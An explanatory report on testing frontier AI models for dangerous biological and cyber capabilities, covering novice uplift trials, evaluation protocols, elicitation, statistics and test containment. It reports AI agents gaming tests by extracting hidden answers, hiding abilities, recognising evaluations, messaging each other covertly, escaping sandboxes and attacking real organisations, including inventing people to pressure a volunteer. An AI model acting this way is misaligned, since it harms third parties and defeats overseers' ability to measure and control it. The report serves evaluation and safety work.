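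The novices with models beat experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without models and 22.2% for virologists. On a test about practical work with human pathogens, they scored 41.3% and experts scored 31%. Experts did better on molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%. The experts could not use AI and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while the novices had up to an hour and a half on these tests. The novices' lead therefore partly reflects the extra time.

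The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices with models. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many fields. Novices with models scored 27.8% on it, and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants had found questions from that exam online, so the result is doubtful evidence that novices can improve on a model's answers.

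The study has other weaknesses. Only ten people answered the question sets, and they alternated between working with and without models instead of doing so in random order. Another 47 people with programming experience did the longer coding tasks, usually one each. Most of those who answered the questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, which gave them little reason to cheat but also little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model. The low scores without models may therefore partly reflect low effort.

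Models made no clear difference on one long virology task, on which people scored 58.2% without them and 53.4% with them. Everyone doing that task had received a published paper describing the key method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants therefore had to read about the method rather than search for it, which would mean that models mainly help people find information. The team had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result needs repeating. Still, planners should decide what a realistic attacker would already have found before they choose what to give the comparison group.

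### Why the results differ

Better models can't explain the difference, because both studies used models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Converting the 4.16 and its interval from odds to success rates also narrows the gap. The interval's lower limit becomes about 2.4 times, slightly below the upper limit of 2.62 from Active Site's pooled analysis. Both studies are therefore barely compatible with an effect of two and a half times, although their best estimates are far apart.

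The type of task probably accounts for much of the rest. A person answering a question on a computer can copy a good answer, but a person in a laboratory still has to carry out the advice, often over several days, and one mistake can ruin the result. Some of this work depends on tacit skill, such as handling cells without contaminating them or recognizing when they are unhealthy. Both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to do something by hand.

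Tacit skill doesn't explain the whole pattern, though. Cell culture is supposed to depend heavily on tacit skill, yet it showed the clearest sign of a benefit. Models did not improve success at cloning, which requires people to analyse DNA sequences and choose the right materials. Hong and colleagues found that the models often got these sequences and materials wrong. SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations and also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026). Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told the Hindustan Times in *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

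The trial's main result may become outdated quickly, because a newer model can correct wrong advice. If the obstacle had been participants' manual skill instead, a better chatbot might not have made much difference.

Users also failed to get the most out of the models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture, though a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. People who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Novices may not know which details to mention or which answers to doubt. In the computer-based study, participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but deferring would hurt them when the advice is wrong. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help, about twice as much as the assisted novices. But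 those models were newer than the ones the novices had used, so poor prompting doesn't account for the whole gap.

The studies also measured success differently. Each correct answer raises the score on a set of questions, whereas participants in the main laboratory sequence had to succeed at every part. If a model helps people through the easy steps but not the hardest one, they will get further without finishing more often. This is roughly what happened in the cloning task, where the model group was ahead at every step except the last.

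### Designing a better trial

Planners should first find out how often people succeed without the model. Active Site consulted experts and ran pilot tests but still overestimated how well novices would do. A pilot should use people like the real participants, working under the same rules for about as long. If 20 such people had tried the main sequence with only the internet, zero or one would probably have finished. The planners' assumption implied almost four, so that result would have been enough to make them reconsider.

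Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, since the model can't add much if most people already succeed. About 30 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise in the success rate from 2% to 30%, but detecting a rise from 2% to 4% would take more than a thousand in each group. A small trial with a very hard task can therefore detect a large effect, but will probably miss a modest one.

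Scoring intermediate steps helps if participants have to pass each step to reach the end. In Active Site's trial, 13% of the participants who could use models reached the official halfway mark for virus production, while 18% passed the final test. The two tests measured different things, and the team had lowered the final pass mark, so the halfway mark wasn't really a step towards the final test.

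Romero-Severson and colleagues suggest dividing the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the one before. Otherwise, when someone fails early, the trial can't test whether the model could have helped them with later segments. But testing segments separately doesn't show how many people could complete the whole process. Planners could let participants attempt the full sequence first, then give those who get stuck a working sample for the next segment.

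Planners should report results for the strongest participants as well as averages, because attackers who spend months on a project may be more like those participants than like the average volunteer. In Active Site's trial, five people in the internet group finished the main sequence. If success at each part had been independent, only about one would have finished, so a few capable people evidently succeeded at several tasks. Performance on a nonverbal reasoning test also predicted success at cell culture.

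Participants with four hours of training may not represent a determined attacker, who could practise with the models for months. Planners could add a third group that receives much more training, or one that works with someone who is skilled at using AI but knows no biology. If this group did much better than ordinary users, the developer would know that its model can give useful help and that most people haven't yet learned how to get it. The extra group makes the trial more expensive, but without it the developer couldn't tell whether a poor result was due to the model or its users.

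### Models that change during the trial

AI can improve faster than researchers can run a trial. Active Site gave the model group access to GPT-5 about six weeks into its eight-week study, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. This was realistic, because an attacker would also switch to a better model, but the result doesn't describe any single model. By the time Hong and colleagues published their findings in February 2026, developers had released more capable models.

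Keeping the same model throughout would give a clearer answer, but about a model that may soon be obsolete. Planners who allow upgrades should record which model each person used and when. They should also save the conversations so that they can put the same questions to later models, which is much quicker than repeating the trial. In the reanalysis that Rodriguez and colleagues describe, models from 2026 gave more accurate advice than those from mid-2025. Such a reanalysis can't show what participants would have asked next after a better answer, or whether they could have followed the advice.

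As of November 2026, no public laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data, but it has no human participants. That year, Anthropic tested how well 33 biologists with PhDs could plan a catastrophic attack with or without its models. Those with models scored 0.64 on average and those without scored 0.37, although none of the plans was judged fully workable. The study tested planning rather than laboratory work, and its participants already had much of the skill that novices lack.

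A standing trial could shorten the wait for results. Researchers would admit new participants every few months and randomly assign them to use the internet alone or the latest models. Success rates with the internet alone should change slowly, so researchers could combine those results across intakes and put most new participants in the model group. Each intake would still need some people without models, because recruitment, equipment and the internet can change. The laboratory and procedures would already be in place when a new model came out, so the first results could arrive in about two months.

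## What must the protocol fix before testing begins?

A protocol settles the prompt, budget, scoring rule and treatment of refusals before anyone knows how these choices will affect the result. Researchers running a trial with novices usually plan it carefully because they get only one chance every few months, but evaluators testing a model alone can change any of these choices and rerun the test in an afternoon. With three budgets, two scoring rules and two ways of treating refusals, they could get twelve results from one model and report the one they liked best, perhaps without realising they had chosen it.

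*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide for outside evaluators, produced by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It describes best practice as approving the experiments, and even a draft of the report, before getting access to the model.

### The contents of a protocol

A protocol should settle at least these points:

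- The exact model version, and who hosts it. Versions with the same name can perform differently, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview. Two companies hosting the same model can also run it with different settings, some of which weaken it. If evaluators don't record these details, nobody can say which model a clean result covers.
- Whether the safeguards are on or off. If they are on, evaluators may mistake refusals for inability. If they are off, the result won't show what an ordinary user could get.
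- The tools. A model may fail only because it lacks software that any attacker would have. With unrestricted internet access, it may succeed only because it found the answer online.
- The budget for each attempt. In its example protocol of 2024, METR, formerly ARC Evals, recommended spending at least twice what a person would cost for the same task, since the agents of the time made little use of more. Newer models do benefit from larger budgets, so this is now too low for a test meant to rule a capability out.
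- The number of tasks, and of attempts at each. Evaluators who decide this as they go may stop when they like the result.
- The scoring rule. Evaluators can report the average success rate or count a single success as a pass. METR preferred the average, partly because a single success depends so much on luck. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so two identical tests would disagree about 45% of the time. Counting a single success makes more sense when an attacker needs to succeed only once and can retry cheaply.
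- How to count refusals and cheating. Evaluators could treat a refusal as a failure, leave it out, or repeat the task with a version that doesn't refuse. Only the last option tests capability.
- Which attempts to exclude. METR wants someone to read the unsuccessful attempts for signs of a faulty test, while other evaluators search the successful ones for cheating. A team that does only the first will tend to raise the score, and a team that does only the second will tend to lower it.
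- The analysis. This includes the main result, the way of combining tasks and the attacker whom the test represents. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* compares stating the attacker in advance to the analysis plans that medical researchers write before a trial. Without such a plan, a team can describe a disappointing result as a test of some other attacker.
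- The stopping rule. If evaluators can keep testing until the model passes, a dangerous model will eventually pass by luck.
- Who may amend the protocol. Somebody has to be able to fix a broken task, but people who want the release to go ahead may find faults mainly in the tasks that the model passed. An amendment should need approval from someone with no stake in the release, and the report should give the results under both the old and new rules where possible.

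### Bringing out the model's best performance

Eliciting a model's capabilities takes experimentation, which seems to conflict with fixing everything in advance. The International Network therefore divides the tasks into three separate sets. Evaluators get to know the model on two to five tasks, improve their prompts and tools on another 70–80%, and keep the remaining 20–30% for the final test. They can change their methods freely until they open the last set. If they tuned their prompts on the same tasks they used for the reported score, that score could be too high because the prompts might suit only those tasks.

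Evaluators can improve the prompts and tools, choose the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. According to UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, research suggests that such techniques can improve performance as much as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold would.

A dangerous model can look safe if testers put too little effort into eliciting its capabilities. METR pointed out that models trained as chat assistants tend to do badly on long independent tasks unless someone works to improve their performance. A developer that wanted a low score could simply put little work into elicitation, without seeing the questions or tampering with the model.

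Running the test more times doesn't make up for poor elicitation, because 300 failures with a poor prompt show only that the model fails with that prompt. Suppose a test detects 95% of dangerous models when elicitation is good, but there is a 20% chance the team has missed a technique the model needs to succeed. The detection rate drops to 76%, far below the roughly 92% that the developer in the earlier worked example needed to act on a clean result.

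Evaluators can improve elicitation by finding out why the model failed. METR (2024) separates "spurious" failures, which have an easy fix, from real limits on what the model can do. A model that submits the right answer in the wrong format has failed spuriously, so evaluators should fix the problem and try again. The Frontier Model Forum adds an intermediate case, in which some attackers could overcome the limit in some circumstances. METR warns that evaluators will overestimate the model if they dismiss a real limit as spurious, and underestimate it if a fixable weakness never shows up as a specific failure. For example, a new technique might improve the model's reasoning on every task, which nobody would have guessed from its mistakes.

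METR considers elicitation good enough if no other team could "rapidly and predictably" do better. It treated a month of work without large gains as moderately good evidence that nobody else could get them easily. Planners can test this directly by giving a second team the tuning tasks and a week to beat the first team's score. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumption that their elicitation was adequate. They think developers can't yet justify many of the assumptions behind evaluations, so this rule would probably make developers admit more uncertainty than they do now.

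### A margin for later improvement

A model can become more capable after its evaluation even if its developer never changes it. Users find better prompts, programmers build better tools, and anyone with the weights can train the model further. The Frontier Model Forum notes that these techniques often improve quickly after a model's release. It suggests leaving a buffer below the threshold, giving the result an expiry date, or both.

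In a hypothetical example, a developer considers a model dangerous if it completes a task in 30% of attempts. Better tools have raised earlier models' success rates by up to 15 percentage points in the year after release. If the result has to remain valid for a year, the developer should lower the threshold to 15%. The developer also has to allow for chance. A model with three successes in 50 attempts has a measured rate of only 6%, but its true rate could plausibly be just under 15%, so it barely passes the evaluation.

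The size of the margin depends on the decision. A company that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, so its margin has to cover years of improvements, including further training by strangers. The margin can be smaller if the company hosts the model itself, because it can test the model again every few months and restrict it if necessary. Developers also need a margin if they test an early version and keep training. The Frontier Model Forum says there aren't yet reliable methods for checking whether later changes have made a model much more capable.

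No margin covers every risk. For example, an attacker might combine a model that is good at ideas with one that is good at carrying them out, and succeed where either model would fail alone. Testing pairs of models would help, but there are too many pairs to test them all.

### Questions the model has already seen

If a model's training text included the test questions, it may answer from memory. Gekker and colleagues give the example of a task in which a model must find a flaw in some code and use it to reach hidden information. If the flaw was in the training data or the model can look it up online, the task tests whether the model can exploit a known flaw but provides little evidence of whether it can find new ones. Cutting off internet access prevents the model from looking up the flaw but makes the test less realistic, because real attackers are online.

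The simplest protection is to write new questions and keep them private. The American standards agency NIST has set up a programme that tests models on blind datasets, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Developers can search their training data for the questions, but a search for exact wording would miss paraphrases and translations. Evaluators without access to that data can compare a model's scores on published questions with its scores on new ones that people find equally hard. If the model gets 80% of the published questions right but only 50% of the new ones, memory is a likely explanation.

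Contamination usually makes a model look more capable than it is and so causes false alarms. It can also give false reassurance when a developer compares a new model with an older one it considers safe. If the older model had memorised the answers and the new one hadn't, the new model could score lower despite being more dangerous.

### What a few attempts can show

A model that has failed every attempt may still succeed later. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which that chance is only 5%:

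p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

When there have been some successes, evaluators can calculate an interval with a lower and an upper limit.

| Result | Success rates consistent with it (95% confidence) |
|---|---:|
| 0 of 10 | up to 26% |
| 0 of 30 | up to 10% |
| 0 of 100 | up to 3% |
| 0 of 300 | up to 1% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

The last two rows match the two Mythos Preview results on AISI's simulated network. The later version succeeded twice as often, but if both versions were equally capable, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur by chance about 37% of the time. Evaluators would need about 40 attempts with each version to tell such rates apart reliably, according to the formula used for novice trials.

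Planners can use the same arithmetic to choose the number of attempts. To show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 10% of the time, they need 29 attempts with no successes, or 46 with at most one. This requirement can conflict with the International Network's suggestion to keep 20–30% of the tasks for the final test. A team with 100 tasks might keep 25, and even if the model failed all of them, the upper bound on its success rate would be 11%. The Network acknowledges that its percentages are a rule of thumb. When the aim is to rule a capability out, planners should set the size of the final set first and tune on the remaining tasks.

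These bounds assume that evaluators chose the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a model succeeds 10% of the time, and a team runs attempts in batches of 29, finding a reason to discard the batch and start again whenever it sees a success. Each batch has a 4.7% chance of no successes, so a team that runs up to five batches has a 21% chance of getting one with no successes. Under METR's protocol, developers may add more runs but must correct for stopping early. A simple correction is to divide the permitted 5% error among the five batches, which raises the size of each from 29 attempts to 44.

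Repeating one task many times is also a poor substitute for using many tasks. If a model fails the same task 300 times, evaluators know that it rarely completes that task, but it might easily complete a slightly different one. Using ten tasks with 30 attempts at each has the same problem. If the model always fails some tasks and always solves others, the extra attempts add almost nothing, and failing all ten leaves an upper bound of 26% on the share of similar tasks it could solve. Lowering that bound to about 1% would take 300 different tasks, and they would have to be a fair sample of the tasks that matter to an attacker.

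In a report on statistical methods, NIST used data from 22 leading models on three benchmarks to illustrate a kind of analysis. Future Ethics explains that this analysis estimates separately how much tasks differ from one another and how much a model's answers to the same question vary between attempts. It also distinguishes accuracy on the test questions from accuracy on the wider class of questions they represent. A decision about harm usually depends on accuracy on the wider class, which is more uncertain. Tasks that are near copies of one another add less information than distinct tasks, so METR suggested giving them less weight in the overall score.

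### One model with three time horizons

A dispute about scoring can matter more than the number of attempts, as METR found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long aSkilled human would take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

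| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which were already scarce. The Decoder reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more.

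METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives readers some protection against a scoring rule chosen to suit the result. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, along with the long-term trend, to judge that the model wasn't far beyond the best existing models. That is reasonable supporting evidence, but a trend can't show whether this model has jumped ahead of it.

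A better protocol would also set a limit on how much cheating is acceptable. For example, it could require evaluators to declare the result inconclusive, repair the tasks and run them again if counting the cheating attempts as successes would move the model across the threshold. How to score cheating depends on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A model that steals the answer to a programming task hasn't shown that it can program, but extracting hidden source code may be the skill that a hacking evaluation tests.

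Evaluators can prevent some of these disputes by closing loopholes before testing begins. In 2025, Hamin and Edelman, of the American government's testing centre CAISI, searched the centre's past test records for cheating. On an internal test of attacks on known software flaws, they found that a model had succeeded by cheating in 4.8% of the records, for example by crashing the server instead of exploiting the intended flaw. The rates they found on two public tests were 0.3% or less. The search may have missed cases, so the true rates could be higher.

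CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that some of CAISI's instructions were unclear. The old prompt for the software-flaw test forbade looking up any additional information, although CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the program's source code, as a human researcher would. The new prompt allows models to download the source code, forbids looking up ready-made attacks, and warns that crashing the server by other means will count as failure. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and lets models in cyber tests install software and visit approved sites.

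METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff didn't consider any of them useful. A model can't pass such a task by tricking a scoring program, but the result depends on what the graders consider useful, so the protocol also has to define what counts as useful.

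### Models that recognise a test

Cheating of this kind raises a model's score, but sandbagging lowers it, which is more dangerous when evaluators want to rule out a capability. To sandbag only on tests, a model would have to recognise them, an ability called evaluation awareness. Recognition alone doesn't prove sandbagging, since a model may recognise a test and still perform as well as it can.

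The evidence for awareness is stronger than the evidence for sandbagging. Besides the general trend that Bengio and colleagues reported, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. But when the model misbehaved in METR's own tests, it was trying to score higher, and METR didn't report any deliberate failures. This shows that a 2026 model will manipulate a test, but not that it will hide a dangerous ability.

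To study concealment, *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 machine-learning conference paper, trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. It then tested how well elicitation techniques brought out the ability without the password. Because the researchers knew the ability was there, they could count how often each technique missed it, which evaluators can't do with an ordinary model. A model that had learned to underperform on its own might behave differently, so a technique that works on the trained models could still fail on that one.

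Evaluators can look for sandbagging by comparing versions of the model or of the test. If a model does much worse when the prompt mentions an evaluation, the wording is affecting its behaviour. A model that fails easy tasks but passes much harder ones may also be sandbagging, and METR treats that pattern as a sign that the overall score is misleading. However, a software fault could cause the same pattern, and a careful sandbagger could avoid it by failing only the hardest tasks.

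Evaluators can also read the transcripts. UK AISI generates thousands of them (*Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts*, 2025), so people need software to help search them. CAISI has several AI models review each transcript, and found it useful to begin with reviewers that flagged too much, because people can dismiss a false alarm but can't correct a case they never see. A transcript can reveal a model giving up for no reason or discussing how to fail, but it is much less useful for showing that a model tried its best.

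The third check is further training on correct solutions. If a small amount of training produces a large jump in the score, the model probably had most of the ability already. If the score doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability. A model could in theory interfere with its own training, but Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives more weight to ordinary failures. The training may need more examples than evaluators have. The model may also do better with a strategy no human would use, so teaching it to copy human solutions could hold it back.

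All three checks are better at exposing sandbagging than at ruling it out. Suppose 10% of dangerous models sandbag on a test that would otherwise detect 95% of dangerous models. If the test misses every sandbagger, its detection rate drops to 85.5%. The checks would have to catch nearly two-thirds of the sandbaggers to raise it to 92%. Nobody has measured how many they catch in models that weren't trained to hide something.

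Many of the checks rely on the model's chain of thought, its written reasoning. METR thinks OpenAI was right not to train against GPT-5.6 Sol's chain of thought, because penalising bad intentions in the text could teach a model to stop writing them down. But the International Network warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and calls measuring such unspoken awareness an open research problem. If a later model wrote fewer suspicious remarks, evaluators couldn't tell from the text whether it had become more honest or better at hiding. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed much less misconduct, and that checking for concealment would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

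The protocol should state what evaluators will do if they find signs that the model knows it is being tested. They could report how often the signs appeared, rerun the affected tasks without the cues that revealed the test, and compare the scores. If the score rises, they should use the higher one. If they can't remove the cues, a low score shouldn't count as evidence that the capability is absent.

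## How is the testing itself kept from causing harm?

To bring out a model's best performance, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it good tools and set it hard problems. Each of these choices also makes an accident more likely. A laboratory trial can injure participants or teach a skill to someone who would misuse it. Test questions and model answers can spread dangerous knowledge. Someone could steal a copy of the model that no longer refuses anything. An AI agent could attack real systems instead of simulated ones, which happened several times in 2026. Evaluators need separate safeguards for the test because they usually have to remove the released product's safeguards.

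### Laboratory trials

In Active Site's 2025 trial, half the novices had access to AI models without safety classifiers, so the team chose tasks that could do little damage. Hong and colleagues report that participants produced an adeno-associated virus, which doesn't cause disease, in human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens. They also assembled DNA in a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* and, in the last task, measured RNA for a human hormone. Nobody combined the tasks into a single procedure, so a participant who passed all five had practised the skills without learning a complete recipe.

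The work took place in a biosafety level 2 laboratory, the second of four levels, which suits agents that pose a moderate hazard. Participants had safety training online and in person before they started. An independent ethics board approved the protocol and every amendment. Participants gave written consent and could withdraw without losing pay for time already spent. They could use the models only on the study's devices during study hours, and software recorded what they did. These records could help staff notice a participant who was asking about a dangerous virus instead of the assigned one, though they don't stop anyone from remembering an answer.

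An advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security commented on the design, assessed the risks of publishing and authorised publication. Two of its ten members represented funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Funders may know a lot about the hazards, but a funder who can block publication could suppress an unwelcome result by calling it dangerous. This trial was a weak test of the arrangement, because the main result suited the Forum's members. A board could let funders' representatives speak about hazards and leave the decision to the other members, as American heart associations do with panellists who have conflicts of interest.

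Surrogate tasks also omit parts of the real project. Active Site's participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or link the steps together, and the team simplified some tasks, especially the cloning. These omissions probably make the surrogate easier than the real thing, so a low success rate is some evidence that few novices could complete a dangerous project. But the omissions can also hide uplift. Suppose 6.6% of people complete the laboratory work with the internet alone and 5.2% do so with models, as in the trial. Suppose also that, of those people, 20% could complete the omitted steps without models and 40% could with them. Overall success would then be 1.3% without models and 2.1% with them. The trial would show no benefit, even though models had raised the overall success rate by more than half.

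A harmless virus may also be easier or harder to produce than a dangerous one, and the novices' results can't show which. Specialists who have worked with both could compare them step by step, and evaluators could publish the overall judgement without the step-by-step details. CSIS argues that safe tests can't perfectly reproduce advanced laboratories or real crises, and shouldn't try to after the recent containment failures, so evaluators should say what their surrogate leaves out.

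### Dangerous knowledge and stolen models

A few hundred questions about why dangerous experiments fail, with expert answers, would make a useful manual for an attacker. Evaluators can keep such questions private or, as SecureBio did with its virology test, leave out the most hazardous material. The model's answers may need even more protection, because a model that outscores experts can write something nobody on the team had thought of.

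Under need-to-know access, each person sees only what their job requires. A programmer who runs the test doesn't have to read the answers, and a grader doesn't have to use the model. Access to models without filters should follow the same rule. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a lapse from May 2025 to April 2026. Most of those chats were presumably harmless, but if one in a million had sought dangerous help, that would be 133 chats. A developer can justify unfiltered access for a few vetted biologists much more easily than for a large group of contractors.

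A copy without safeguards is also more useful to a thief, who wouldn't have to remove them. The safeguards OpenAI requires during development for models at its Critical level should therefore cover the testing period. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes security work that the company stepped up in April. It reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. It is also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

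Some harm scenarios depend on state secrets, such as details of weapon design. A government institute with security-cleared staff can write and grade these tests, then tell the developer only the result. This secrecy makes it harder for the institute and the developer to work together. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* says such partnerships are most effective when technical teams work closely together. A developer's engineers can't correct a poor prompt or a missing tool if they aren't allowed to see how the institute ran the test.

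Secrecy also shields evaluators from criticism. If a developer reports only that experts found no significant uplift, outsiders can't tell whether the tasks were too hard, the graders too lenient or the elicitation too weak. CSIS recommends disclosing enough about methods and limitations for an audit, but not instructions that would enable misuse. Evaluators could publish the type of attacker, the number of tasks and attempts, the scoring rule, the agreement between graders and the uncertainty in the result. Little of this would help an attacker. Because the public can't inspect the tasks, a second cleared team could do so.

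### Agents that attacked real systems

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 originated in OpenAI's training runs two months earlier. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May, agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave one another messages. Late that month, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such warning signs. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the security team rebuilt the affected service. The leaders handling the outage didn't understand why the messages mattered, and the cyber evaluations resumed.

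Within days the agents were communicating again. They broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and then into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI did not discover that its agents were responsible until 20 July.

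OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 runs, a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems. These runs affected three organisations, and the earliest dated from April. They involved an environment at Irregular, the testing firm. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had live internet access, although the models were told in their prompt that it had none.

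In one case, the fictional target shared its name with a real website, and a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything. OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case at Irregular, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI also says that Irregular has reported related incidents involving other labs.

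AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which AISI deliberately connected its agents to the internet, partly so that they could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a volunteer into approving it, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

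AISI's figure is 8% of runs and Anthropic's is about one run in 23,500, but the two aren't comparable because AISI counted any action outside the permitted scope, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's runs also weren't independent, since one bad run could lead to others. One agent left accounts and instructions in public, and later agents found and used them.

Tasks that the agents couldn't solve contributed to the incidents at OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic. OpenAI's evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages during the attack. AISI had misconfigured some prompts, which led agents to believe that no legitimate solution existed. In two of Anthropic's three cases, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and went looking elsewhere. A broken task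 is therefore a safety problem as well as a scoring problem. Repairing the tasks wouldn't be enough, though, because some of AISI's agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed.

Anthropic became more critical of its models. On 30 July it called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August it described both a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. It said the models may have explained away evidence that their targets were real, and that they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release audits hadn't led it to expect misalignment this severe. It has since added a test in which the task is broken and has no permitted solution.

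Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real system and continued its attack, while a newer research model stopped when it realised its target was real. The newer model's behaviour is encouraging, but it stopped in only one run, and only after it had broken in. Evaluators shouldn't rely on a model's restraint to prevent harm during testing.

### What the testers changed

All three organisations stopped some of their testing and then restarted with tighter controls.

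| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stopped | The cyber evaluation involved, and later some training | External cyber evaluations of unreleased models, internal ones briefly, and higher-risk training environments for several weeks | The related evaluations, and internal access to the most capable models |
| Internet access | Restricts it, and adds barriers so that one breach doesn't open a way out | Turns it off by default in cyber evaluations, with exceptions case by case | Requires a justification each time |
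| Monitoring | Monitors reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person | Is building live monitoring that can flag or block actions |
| Isolation | Is building more isolated sandboxes and attacking them continuously to find weaknesses | Moved high-risk cyber tests to stronger sandboxes and has models try to escape | Is adding finer network controls and limiting in advance what an agent could do outside its task |

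OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour involved, so a different kind of attack would be a harder test.

Responses also need to be fast. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is the right default, since a needless pause usually does far less harm than an attack. But the malicious software from Anthropic's test was online for only about an hour. If it spread at a steady rate, a response after half an hour would have come too late for seven or eight of the 15 systems. Blocking an action before it happens is safer, and OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown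 for severe cases.

### Realism and containment

An agent tested without internet access may fail because it lacks something a criminal could get online. Instead of giving it an open connection, evaluators can supply the tools in advance, allow only approved sites, or build a fake internet with invented companies and people. Even a limited connection can let an agent escape. OpenAI's agents did so through an internal service that existed only to let them install software.

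Planners can use the earlier worked example to judge how much risk a realistic test justifies. There, a test that detects 95% of dangerous models is worth 0.31, on a scale where restricting a safe system is a loss of 1. Suppose cutting off the internet lowers detection to 93%. The test is then worth 0.11, so internet access adds 0.20. If a serious incident during testing would be a loss of 5, internet access is justified only if it raises the chance of an incident by less than four percentage points. Over 122 runs, that is an added risk of less than about one in 3,000 per run. Even if the test were useless offline, the limit would rise only to about six percentage points across all runs.

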